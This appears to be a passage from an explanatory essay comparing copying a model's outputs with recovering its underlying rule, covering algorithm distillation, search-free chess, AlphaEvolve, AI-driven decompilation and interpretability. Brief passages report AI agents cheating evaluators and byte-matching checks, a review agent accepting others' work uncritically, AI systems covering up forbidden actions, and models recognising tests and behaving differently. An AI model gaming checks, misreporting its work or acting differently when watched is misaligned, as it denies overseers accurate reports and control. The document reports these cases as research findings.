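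The table compares the best known guarantees for finding a tree of size s when each input consists of d yes-or-no values. The first two rows assume all inputs are equally likely.

| What the student can use | Time needed |
|---|---|
| The teacher's weights, if the weighted sums exist | Polynomial in d, s and the size of the network |
| Answers to questions the student chooses | About d² × s^O(log log s) |
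| Answers to random questions | d^O(log s) |

If the last bound is taken as d^(log₂ s), with d = 100, doubling the tree's size multiplies the time by 100. With access to the weights, doubling the tree's size multiplies the time by at most a fixed factor, whatever the value of d. These are upper limits for known methods, so a better method for learning from answers could narrow the difference. Boix-Adserà also tested the algorithm on deep networks trained to compute decision trees and recovered the trees.

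Access to the teacher can also greatly reduce the number of examples needed. If the simpler kind of model can match every possible teacher as closely as desired, a student needs only on the order of

log(1/δ) / ε

sample inputs to disagree with its teacher on at most a share ε of inputs, with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to about 300, up to a constant factor. The number does not depend on how many possible teachers or students there are, because the student already knows the teacher's answer to every question. The samples only show which questions are common.

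The theorem doesn't give a fast way to find the simpler model. If no simple model matches the teacher closely, finding the best approximation can take many more samples. The decision-tree method also depends on the network having the right internal structure, and many networks compute things that no small tree can express. Nanda and colleagues had to work out their network's trigonometric method largely by hand. Extraction also copies the teacher's mistakes, but a person can read a small tree and correct a wrong branch.

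## Copying a teacher that is still learning

The teachers discussed so far mostly had a fixed level of skill, but many real teachers improve while the student watches. Suppose the faulty adder checks some of its sums each week and corrects its mistakes, raising its accuracy from 50% to 90% in two months. A student that copies the adder's latest answers will score 90% and stay there, while one that copies how the adder corrects itself could continue to 95% and beyond after the lessons end.

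This second student would outperform everything in its training data but not its teacher, because the adder would have improved just as much with the same extra weeks. The student's limit would depend on how far the teacher's way of learning can go, rather than on the best performance the teacher has shown.

### Why a frozen copy might stop improving

Byrnes (2026), in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that imitation cannot in practice copy a powerful learning process. His example is a deep Q-network, a kind of program that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. A transformer watches one learn the game Breakout over a million steps, starting from random play. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it choose the most likely next move again and again. Byrnes asks whether it will keep improving over the next 10 million moves, until it plays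 far better than anything it saw. He thinks it will not, even if its context window (the record a model can read at once) holds all 10 million moves. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. The deep Q-network improves because an update rule keeps changing its weights, and later changes build on earlier ones.
2. The transformer's weights no longer change. Only its activations, the temporary values it computes from its context, can differ from one move to the next.
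3. To improve as the deep Q-network would, the transformer must therefore use its activations to reproduce what the update rule does to the other network's weights.
4. No practical transformer can do this over millions of steps for a large learning algorithm with a different design.

He concludes that the only practical way to find out what the teacher would become is to run the teacher's own learning algorithm, and that doing so is no longer imitation learning.

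Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a few weight updates. One commenter on the post stated the limit more precisely, arguing that a single pass through D layers can perform at most about D steps of gradient descent, however long the context is, because each step needs the result of the previous one. The commenter therefore attributed the limit to the transformer's design, not to imitation. A recurrent network does not have this limit, because each of its steps builds on the state left by the previous one.

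Byrnes agreed that a recurrent network with a billion numbers in its state could in principle imitate changes to a billion weights. He doubted, without giving detailed reasons, that training would ever find such a network or that anyone could afford to run it. Another commenter reported that a small recurrent network had learned to imitate a simple learning algorithm on runs of 50 steps and kept learning successfully up to step 100. In this case, a copied learning process did continue past its training length, though on a very small scale.

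### Why an ideal imitator would succeed

Byrnes grants that an imitator with unlimited computing power could copy the deep Q-network's learning. He has in mind Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible program and favours short ones that fit the data. One of those programs is the deep Q-network, including its update rule. After enough observations, the ideal imitator would settle on that program and could run it forward for any number of steps.

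Training a transformer searches a much smaller set, limited to what a pass through that transformer can compute. More data leads to the best match in that set, but Byrnes argues that nothing in it comes close to the real learning algorithm. Searching over learning algorithms directly takes too much compute, because testing each candidate means running it. He estimates that even ambitious searches have covered only about 100 bits' worth of choices, while a 10-kilobyte program contains 80,000 bits.

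He draws the same distinction for human teachers. In his view, a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an introductory subject, but it cannot imitate the process of studying well enough to reproduce years of work on a field that does not yet exist.

### Notes, stored activations and longer training

One objection is that a model does not have to learn everything in a single pass. It can write notes to itself, such as where to look the next time it meets a certain kind of bug. Each token it writes becomes input to its first layer, so results from late layers can reach early ones. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can run up to 100,000 layers in sequence.

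Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which engineers train a language model on text with all linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, removed. They then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask difficult questions that the books do not answer directly. He predicts that the model will fail. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and the model would have to work through that whole chain in a single pass for each word it produces. Writing notes would not help, because notes are only more text, and the textbooks already contain good explanations. A human student would succeed because weeks of study change her brain, and her notes alone would not spare her earlier self that study.

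The commenter who raised the objection agreed that current models would probably fail this test. But reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try another when one doesn't work. Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment, so neither prediction has direct support.

A related objection is that a transformer stores activations for every earlier token, and these influence its choice of the next word much as weights do. A model could form a detailed representation of "matrix" at the end of an explanation and use it later. Byrnes points out that stored activations cannot carry information from a later layer to an earlier one. If the model needs seven layers to build a concept, its fourth layer cannot use that concept when it reads the next word. The model can only get around this by writing the concept down, so the disagreement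 again depends on how much written notes can convey.

Stored activations can hold some of what a model has learned. *From Memories to Maps* (Fang, 2025) studied a transformer trained on planning tasks based on rodent behaviour. The transformer saved intermediate computations in its memory tokens and used them when choosing an action. These tasks did not require a long chain of new concepts like the one in linear algebra.

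Another commenter suggested that longer reinforcement learning would teach the skill, since learning during an attempt helps a model more when the attempt is long. Byrnes thinks his argument rules this out too, because the result is still a frozen network that has to simulate a different learner. Someone else noted that models already complete programming tasks that take people eight hours, including the time people need to learn an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks without learning anything new. This may be right, but it makes his claim hard to test, because a large training set nearly always contains the concepts an ordinary task requires.

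### What language models have invented since

Byrnes supported his prediction with reports that language models fall back on familiar concepts when the work is innovative enough. He also said that mathematicians seemed to agree that the models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks.

AI mathematics has advanced a great deal since then. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous problems that had been open for decades.

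Models can therefore find important ideas that experts had missed. It is less clear whether they have created concepts that a new field could build on. The models had trained on existing mathematics in the fields they worked in, so their success does not answer the linear algebra question.

In the discussion, a commenter cited a newly published system that seemed to make progress much as human mathematicians do, though it had probably not produced useful new concepts. Byrnes replied that the system relied on a proof checker to check which of its proofs were valid, whereas people did mathematics long before proof checkers existed.

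None of this tests pure imitation, because the leading models had undergone reinforcement learning after pretraining and proof checkers verified many of their results. Byrnes distinguishes his claim about imitation from his broader doubts about language models, and admitted that he had moved between them too loosely in his post.

### Algorithm distillation

DeepMind researchers had tried to copy a learning process directly several years earlier. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, used this procedure:

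1. Run a reinforcement-learning algorithm from scratch on many tasks, and save every observation, action and reward from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones.
2. Train a transformer to predict each action from the history before it.
3. Freeze the transformer and give it a new task with an empty context. Its own actions and their rewards then fill the context.

The loss is the one used in behavioural cloning, except that the student sees a history long enough to show the teacher improving:

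−Σ log P(action_t | earlier observations, actions and rewards; current observation)

In Dark Room, the student moves around a 9-by-9 grid and sees only its own position. It has 20 steps per episode to find an invisible goal, which stays in the same place across episodes. In Dark Key-to-Door, it must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. There are 6,561 possible tasks, and the student saw fewer than 2,000 of them in training. Watermaze is a three-dimensional version with camera images. The student also played a *bandit*, a game of repeatedly choosing among ten options with unknown rewards. The odd-numbered options usually gave higher rewards in training, but the even-numbered ones did in the test.

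The student improved from episode to episode on all of these tasks without any change to its weights. In the reversed bandit, it did nearly as well as the algorithm it had copied. A student trained only on expert play failed to explore in most of the tasks. In Dark Key-to-Door, the student began to improve only when its context covered about one episode, and it needed two to four episodes of context for near-optimal results.

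Laskin and colleagues also found that the student needed less experience to learn than its teacher did. This was largely because of how they had recorded the teacher. In the Dark tasks, the teacher ran 100 copies of itself in parallel and learned from all of them, but each saved history showed only one. The teacher therefore appeared to improve with about a hundredth of the experience it had actually used. They got a similar effect from a single-copy teacher by keeping only every tenth episode. The teacher still reached a slightly higher final score, although it used a separate network for each task.

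### Learning the task or learning to learn

A forum post, *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, argues that these students may not have copied a learning algorithm. The 81 Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is, so a student can wander until its context contains an episode that ended in a reward, then return to the same place. The student trained on expert play failed, but that does not rule out this explanation, because experts always reach the goal and so that student never saw what to do when no reward came. According to the post, the evidence would have been more convincing if a student trained on Dark Room had learned a clearly different task, such as collecting keys to open boxes.

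The reversed bandit is somewhat better evidence, because the student had to go against the pattern in its training data. But a short rule, "prefer the option that has given the best rewards so far", would also do well on that task.

Byrnes compares the student to someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video-game boss and then beats it in two, having learned how to beat the boss rather than how to learn. As a better test, he proposes ending the training histories well before the teacher stops improving and seeing whether the student exceeds everything it saw. Laskin and colleagues came close to this test when they filled the context with a weak player's history and the student improved until it was nearly optimal. But the student's training histories had continued until the teacher played well, so it had already seen good play on similar tasks. Byrnes makes the same complaint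 about *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025), which used a different kind of sequence model. None of the learning curves he examined there showed the student outperforming what it had seen its teacher do.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derived what a perfect student would do after a history x:

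P(action | x) = Σ P(task | x) × P(teacher's action | x, task)

An ideal student works out which task it probably faces and then acts as the teacher would at that stage of learning. It would therefore learn at the teacher's pace and reach the same final level. When the possible tasks are few and similar, identifying the task may be most of what the student needs to learn, so success on such tasks is weak evidence that it has copied a general learning method.

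### Later experiments

A student that copies a learner also copies its inefficiency. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms are designed to change their behaviour slowly, so their histories contain many repeated mistakes. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, Son, Lee and Kim (2025) trained students to predict both the teacher's choices and the results of actions. The student could then compare the predicted outcomes of several actions and take the best one. Premise 2 of the ceiling argument no longer holds in this case, because the student does not sample from the copied distribution unchanged.

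The table gives success rates in per cent on simulated robot-arm tasks for one type of student and two teachers, the algorithms PPO and SAC.

| Teacher | Student | Reach | Push | Pick and place | Sweep | Insert peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Imitation only | 100 | 94 | 95 | 96 | 76 |
| PPO | With planning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |
| SAC | Imitation only | 85 | 65 | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| SAC | With planning | 85 | 69 | 20 | 3 | 3 |

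Planning helped, but the choice of teacher mattered far more. Son and colleagues had not tuned SAC for these tasks, and planning could not make up for the poor histories SAC produced.

Long histories are another difficulty, because a student forgets whatever drops out of its context window. Ma and colleagues interrupted a bandit game with a stretch of useless steps. A student with a short window forgot what it had learned and had to explore again. A student with a long window handled 50 useless steps, the number used in training, but did much worse with 100 or 200. A student that repeatedly compressed its history into a small memory matched its teacher in both longer tests.

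In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) argue that neither high average reward nor success on new tasks proves that a student can adapt when its surroundings change. Old evidence can become misleading, so they recommend changing the task partway through and measuring how well the student recovers. In Dark Room, moving the goal would reveal a student that could only return to the last place it found a reward.

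Newer models cover a wider range of tasks. *Vintix II* (2026) tested one model on 46 unfamiliar tasks in 10 domains. Given a few expert demonstrations, the model reached 78% to 102% of the demonstrator's score in four of the domains. This is good evidence that a model can learn a new skill from its context, but not that it can improve far beyond its demonstrator.

The clearest case of a copied update rule comes from Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*. One of their teachers was SARSA, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from a list of weights, w. After n steps of experience it changes them to

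new w = w + (α/n) Σ [r_(i+1) + γ w·φ_(i+1) − w·φ_i] φ_i

Here φ_i describes the situation and action at step i, r_(i+1) is the reward that follows, γ discounts later rewards, and α sets the size of the change. The student, a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, received w and the recent experience as input and learned to output the new w. Liang and Lai proved that such a network can compute the update exactly, and that training reaches this solution if it starts close enough to it.

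The student trained on 5,000 small random tasks and was tested on 100 new ones, with each output fed back in as the next input. The student's results closely followed the teacher's over many updates. Both ended slightly below the best possible score because SARSA's value estimates were too simple for the tasks.

This frozen student can keep learning because its input contains the changing weights, so it has to compute only one update per pass. It doesn't have to simulate millions of updates in activations alone, which Byrnes considers impossible. It also had much more help than the transformer in his Breakout example. Liang and Lai built the storage for the weights and showed the student each of the teacher's updates, while that transformer is given only the game and has to infer the update rule from how the play changes.

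## When learning the rule is worth its cost

Recovering a rule usually takes more work than copying answers. It may require extra data, a specially designed network, much longer training or a search that could fail. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how often people will use the student and how much its errors harm them.

### A break-even calculation

Let C be the extra cost of learning the rule, N the number of uses and L the loss from one error. Learning the rule pays when

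C < N × (copy's error rate − rule's error rate) × L

Suppose the extra cost of learning the rule, C, is 900 units, each error loses one unit, and the rule never errs. A model that imitates the teacher and errs on 2% of familiar inputs loses 0.02 units per use, so learning the rule breaks even after 900 / 0.02 = 45,000 uses. Now suppose a tenth of the inputs are unlike anything in the training data, and the imitating model errs on 30% of those. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 4.8%, so learning the rule breaks even after 900 / 0.048 = 18,750 uses.

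| Share of unfamiliar inputs | Copy's error rate | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 45,000 |
| 1% | 2.3% | About 39,500 |
| 10% | 4.8% | 18,750 |
| 30% | 10.4% | About 8,700 |

In the 10% case, if running the rule costs 0.01 units more per use than running the copy, the saving per use falls from 0.048 to 0.038 units and the break-even point rises to about 23,700 uses. If it costs 0.05 units more per use, the saving disappears and there is no break-even point.

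An engineer can measure the copy's error rate on familiar inputs by holding back some of the training data. Its error rate on unfamiliar inputs is much harder to estimate, because nobody has a sample of them in advance. The number of uses depends on demand and on how soon something better replaces the student. The cost of finding the rule is predictable in a few cases, such as Angluin's query learning, which has a known limit on the number of questions. More often, the attempt might fail. If it has an even chance of success and costs 900 units either way, the break-even point doubles from 18,750 uses to 37,500.

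### Chess without search

A computer could play chess perfectly by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, but there are far too many, so Stockfish examines only a small share of them before each move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested whether a network could learn the results of this search and then play without searching.

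"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" used Stockfish to label positions from 10 million Lichess games. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each, which produced 15.3 billion labels. The largest student, a transformer with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates. It plays by scoring each legal move and choosing the best. AlphaGo Zero's network also learned from a search, but it was then used to guide further searches, whereas this student plays without any search.

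The student reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people on Lichess. Against other programs, its rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the student's lower rating against programs. People often resign lost games while programs play on, programs may punish tactical slips more severely, and the two groups play each other so rarely that their ratings may not be comparable.

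The next table gives ratings from a tournament between programs, along with the average time per move on 1,000 opening positions. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned by playing against itself.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved | Time per move (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, no search | 2299 | 95.4% | 57 |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | 2711 | 99.8% | 1,525 |
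| Leela's move-choosing network, no search | 2292 | 88.6% | 4 |
| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6% | 116 |

The student moves about 27 times as fast as its teacher, Stockfish. But Stockfish took 8,864 days on a single processor to produce the labels, so the student must play about 520 million moves to save that much time, even before counting its training. The comparison also overstates the student's speed advantage, because Stockfish had to spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including hopeless ones, which is not how people normally run it. Leela with search took only twice as long as the student and was much stronger than either. Ruoss and colleagues call their models too slow to be practical. They also warn against close comparisons, since the programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive.

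Some of the student's weaknesses come from information missing from its inputs and labels. Its input is only the current position, so it cannot detect when a move would cause a draw by threefold repetition. All forced wins have the same label, 100%, so the student may switch between winning plans without finishing any of them, and sometimes draws or even loses. Ruoss and colleagues added a check for repetitions. They also let Stockfish choose among the student's top five moves when both the student and Stockfish rated all five as near-certain wins, so the rating of 2895 reflects a small amount of help from the teacher.

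In tests with a smaller student, the kind of label mattered more than the quality of the teacher. Giving Stockfish ten times as long to compute each label did not clearly improve the student. Training on Stockfish's estimates for every move, instead of only the move it chose, raised the share of puzzles solved from 66% to 83%. This was mostly because each position then supplied about 30 labels instead of one.

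### Better wheels without better theories

People can also improve a tool they do not understand. In 2019, Derex and colleagues gave French university students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible, then passed their last two settings and the results to the next person in a chain of five.

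The wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the axle and on where the centre of mass lies at the start. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first person to 145.7 for the fifth, with a maximum possible speed of about 154. The students' understanding did not improve. When asked which of two wheels would be faster, the first person in each chain averaged 4.6 correct answers out of ten and the last person averaged 4.5.

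In another 14 chains, the students also wrote down a theory of how the wheel worked and passed it on. Their wheels improved at about the same rate as those in the chains without theories. Most of the theories mentioned only one of the two factors, or neither. Students who inherited a theory about the distance from the axle mostly tried balanced wheels, so they saw little of the effect of moving the centre of mass. They understood the effect of distance better than students without a theory, but understood the effect of the centre of mass worse. With only two factors, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. Derex and colleagues think that a partial theory would do more harm in a problem with many factors.

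Learning a partial rule therefore takes effort and can also keep people from trying things the rule does not cover. But these students did more than imitate. They got outside feedback by seeing how fast each wheel rolled, and they kept the settings that worked. They also had some useful intuitions. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the researcher Morin points out that they avoided settings that reduced both acceleration and speed. Since everyone used the same wheel and track, the experiment did not test whether understanding would have helped if the task changed.

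### Programs found by search

Finding an explicit rule becomes much cheaper when a computer can propose and test candidates without human help. *CodeEvolve* (2025) credits FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, as a pioneer of this approach with language models. DeepMind followed it in 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which works roughly as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes:

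1. A person supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
2. A language model sees some of the programs found so far and writes modified versions.
3. The system runs the new programs, and the evaluator scores them.
4. The best correct programs go back into the collection, along with enough variety to keep the search from settling too early, and the process repeats.

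The language model proposes ideas without training on the problem, and the evaluator selects which to keep, so a program can be better than anything the model would have written on its first attempt. AlphaEvolve has improved data-centre scheduling, circuits for AI chips and methods of matrix multiplication, according to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026). Several of the later systems cited in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) write faster code for graphics chips.

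The approach suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One example is filling a grid with as many ones as possible so that no two rows have ones in the same two columns. A 3-by-3 grid can hold six, with the rows 011, 101 and 110. Checking a large grid only requires comparing its rows, but finding the best one is very hard. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a system modelled on AlphaEvolve to set new records on problems in this family.

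Using a language model to search for a program takes a lot of computation at first, but the finished program runs without the model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes using AlphaEvolve mainly to write search programs, which then look for mathematical objects efficiently and on a large scale. A person can also read the program and test it on larger inputs than the evaluator used.

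A good score does not guarantee a good rule, however. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's programs sometimes raised their scores by tricks, such as returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator mishandled. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The winning programs grew complicated, and their improvement over the starting program was smaller on test data than during the search. Setting up a suitable evaluator also took a lot of work. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* notes that clinical medicine and the social sciences often lack cheap, clear evaluators.

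### Rebuilding source code from finished programs

Programmers write software as readable source code, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions. Decompilation reverses this step, recovering readable code from a program that already works. The recovered code doesn't add to what the program can do, but it lets people fix bugs or move the program to a different type of computer.

TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* attributes a rush of decompilation projects in autumn 2026 largely to an automatic test. In a *matching* decompilation, the rebuilt source code must compile to the same bytes as the original, and an AI agent can check this repeatedly without human help. Better tools also contributed, and many of the projects built on five or six years of volunteer work.

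*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project, led by Maurice Heumann, that went ahead without the test. Four AI agents rebuilt about 80% of a first-person shooter in a month. The game started and loaded its maps, and the code was easy to read, but much of the code was wrong. The agents had invented some logic, left out other parts and replaced simple memory lookups with far slower ones. One agent was supposed to review the other three agents' work, but it tended to accept whatever reasons they gave in their comments.

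Heumann then added an automatic check against the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* reports that the agents first tried to cheat the check, but that by October the project had rebuilt 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched byte for byte. A function that does not match may still behave correctly, since different instructions can do the same thing.

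Heumann put the cost of the 600 to 700 billion tokens at about €1,200 through subscriptions, or at least $200,000 without them. The cost of finding a rule can vary more than a hundredfold with the price of computing alone. At the subscription price, the project could be worthwhile even for a game with few players.

The byte-for-byte test compares the new code with the old program, so it measures fidelity rather than task performance, and matching code must reproduce any bugs in the original. Heumann's team had planned to fix bugs and modernise the game from the start, but postponed this because every deliberate change made it harder to tell improvements from mistakes.

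### The cost of explaining a network

Learning how a network works takes further effort. Someone who needs sums modulo 113 gains nothing from learning that the network computes them with angles. An explanation is worth the effort if it reveals a fault that tests would miss or helps someone change the network safely. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes an early paper that compared explaining a network to turning a compiled program back into source code. But researchers can't compile a description in words and check the result against the original byte for byte, as they could with source code.

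Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain language models completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, because complete explanations had proved difficult and more urgent needs had arisen. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text can miss more. In some incidents, AI systems had also attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to find the causes.

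Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier helped figure out how the modular-addition network works.

A partial explanation of a model can be useful even when we don't know how the rest of it works. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% when Anthropic tested it, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

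In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. Accurate reconstruction does not prove that a description is true, so the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods. Lindsey considers such tools not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

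A partial explanation of a model can be a better choice than a complete one that costs much more. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model has a 1% chance of a hidden fault that would cost 50,000 units, an expected loss of 500. A partial explanation that costs 300 units and finds the fault 70% of the time would save 350 on average, for a net gain of 50. A complete explanation that always finds the fault would save 500 on average, so it would not be worth a cost of 5,000.

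Learning the underlying rule may be getting easier. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but after ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% were. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in language models can be described briefly and that the descriptions help predict when the neurons fire. As testingthewaters notes, nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether these findings apply to the laboratories' unpublished designs. Even if researchers understood each neuron, they would still have to explain how the neurons combine.

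### Conditions that favour each choice

| Condition | Favours copying | Favours learning the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | New inputs resemble the training examples | Many inputs are unfamiliar, or the task will change |
| Number of uses | Few | Many |
| Cost of an error | Small and easy to repair | Large or irreversible |
| Teacher quality | The teacher is rarely wrong | The teacher makes consistent errors |
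| Verifier | It catches the copy's errors in use | It can score candidate rules automatically |

These conditions can offset one another. In the example with 10% unfamiliar inputs, raising the harm from each error from one unit to ten cuts the break-even point from 18,750 uses to 1,875, so learning the rule may be worthwhile even for a rarely used system if its failures are serious. Unfamiliar inputs matter less if they all come from a narrow range. The model that predicted orbits without Newton's law would be good enough for someone who only needed to predict more orbits of the same kind.

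If a teacher is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, a perfect copy loses so little accuracy that learning the rule takes 900,000 uses to break even. If the teacher is consistently wrong on 10%, learning the rule breaks even after 9,000 uses, although the teacher's answers may also make the rule harder to find. Copying takes the fewest resources when the teacher already exists, as the distillation scaling law implies.

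A verifier can strengthen the case for either learning the rule or copying the teacher, depending on when it is available. During development, it can drive an automatic search for the rule. During use, it can flag the copy's wrong answers for a slower but more reliable method to correct. Suppose the copy errs 4.8% of the time, the verifier catches every error at almost no cost, and each correction costs 0.1 units. The copy then loses only 0.0048 units per use, and the rule would need 187,500 uses to recover its cost.
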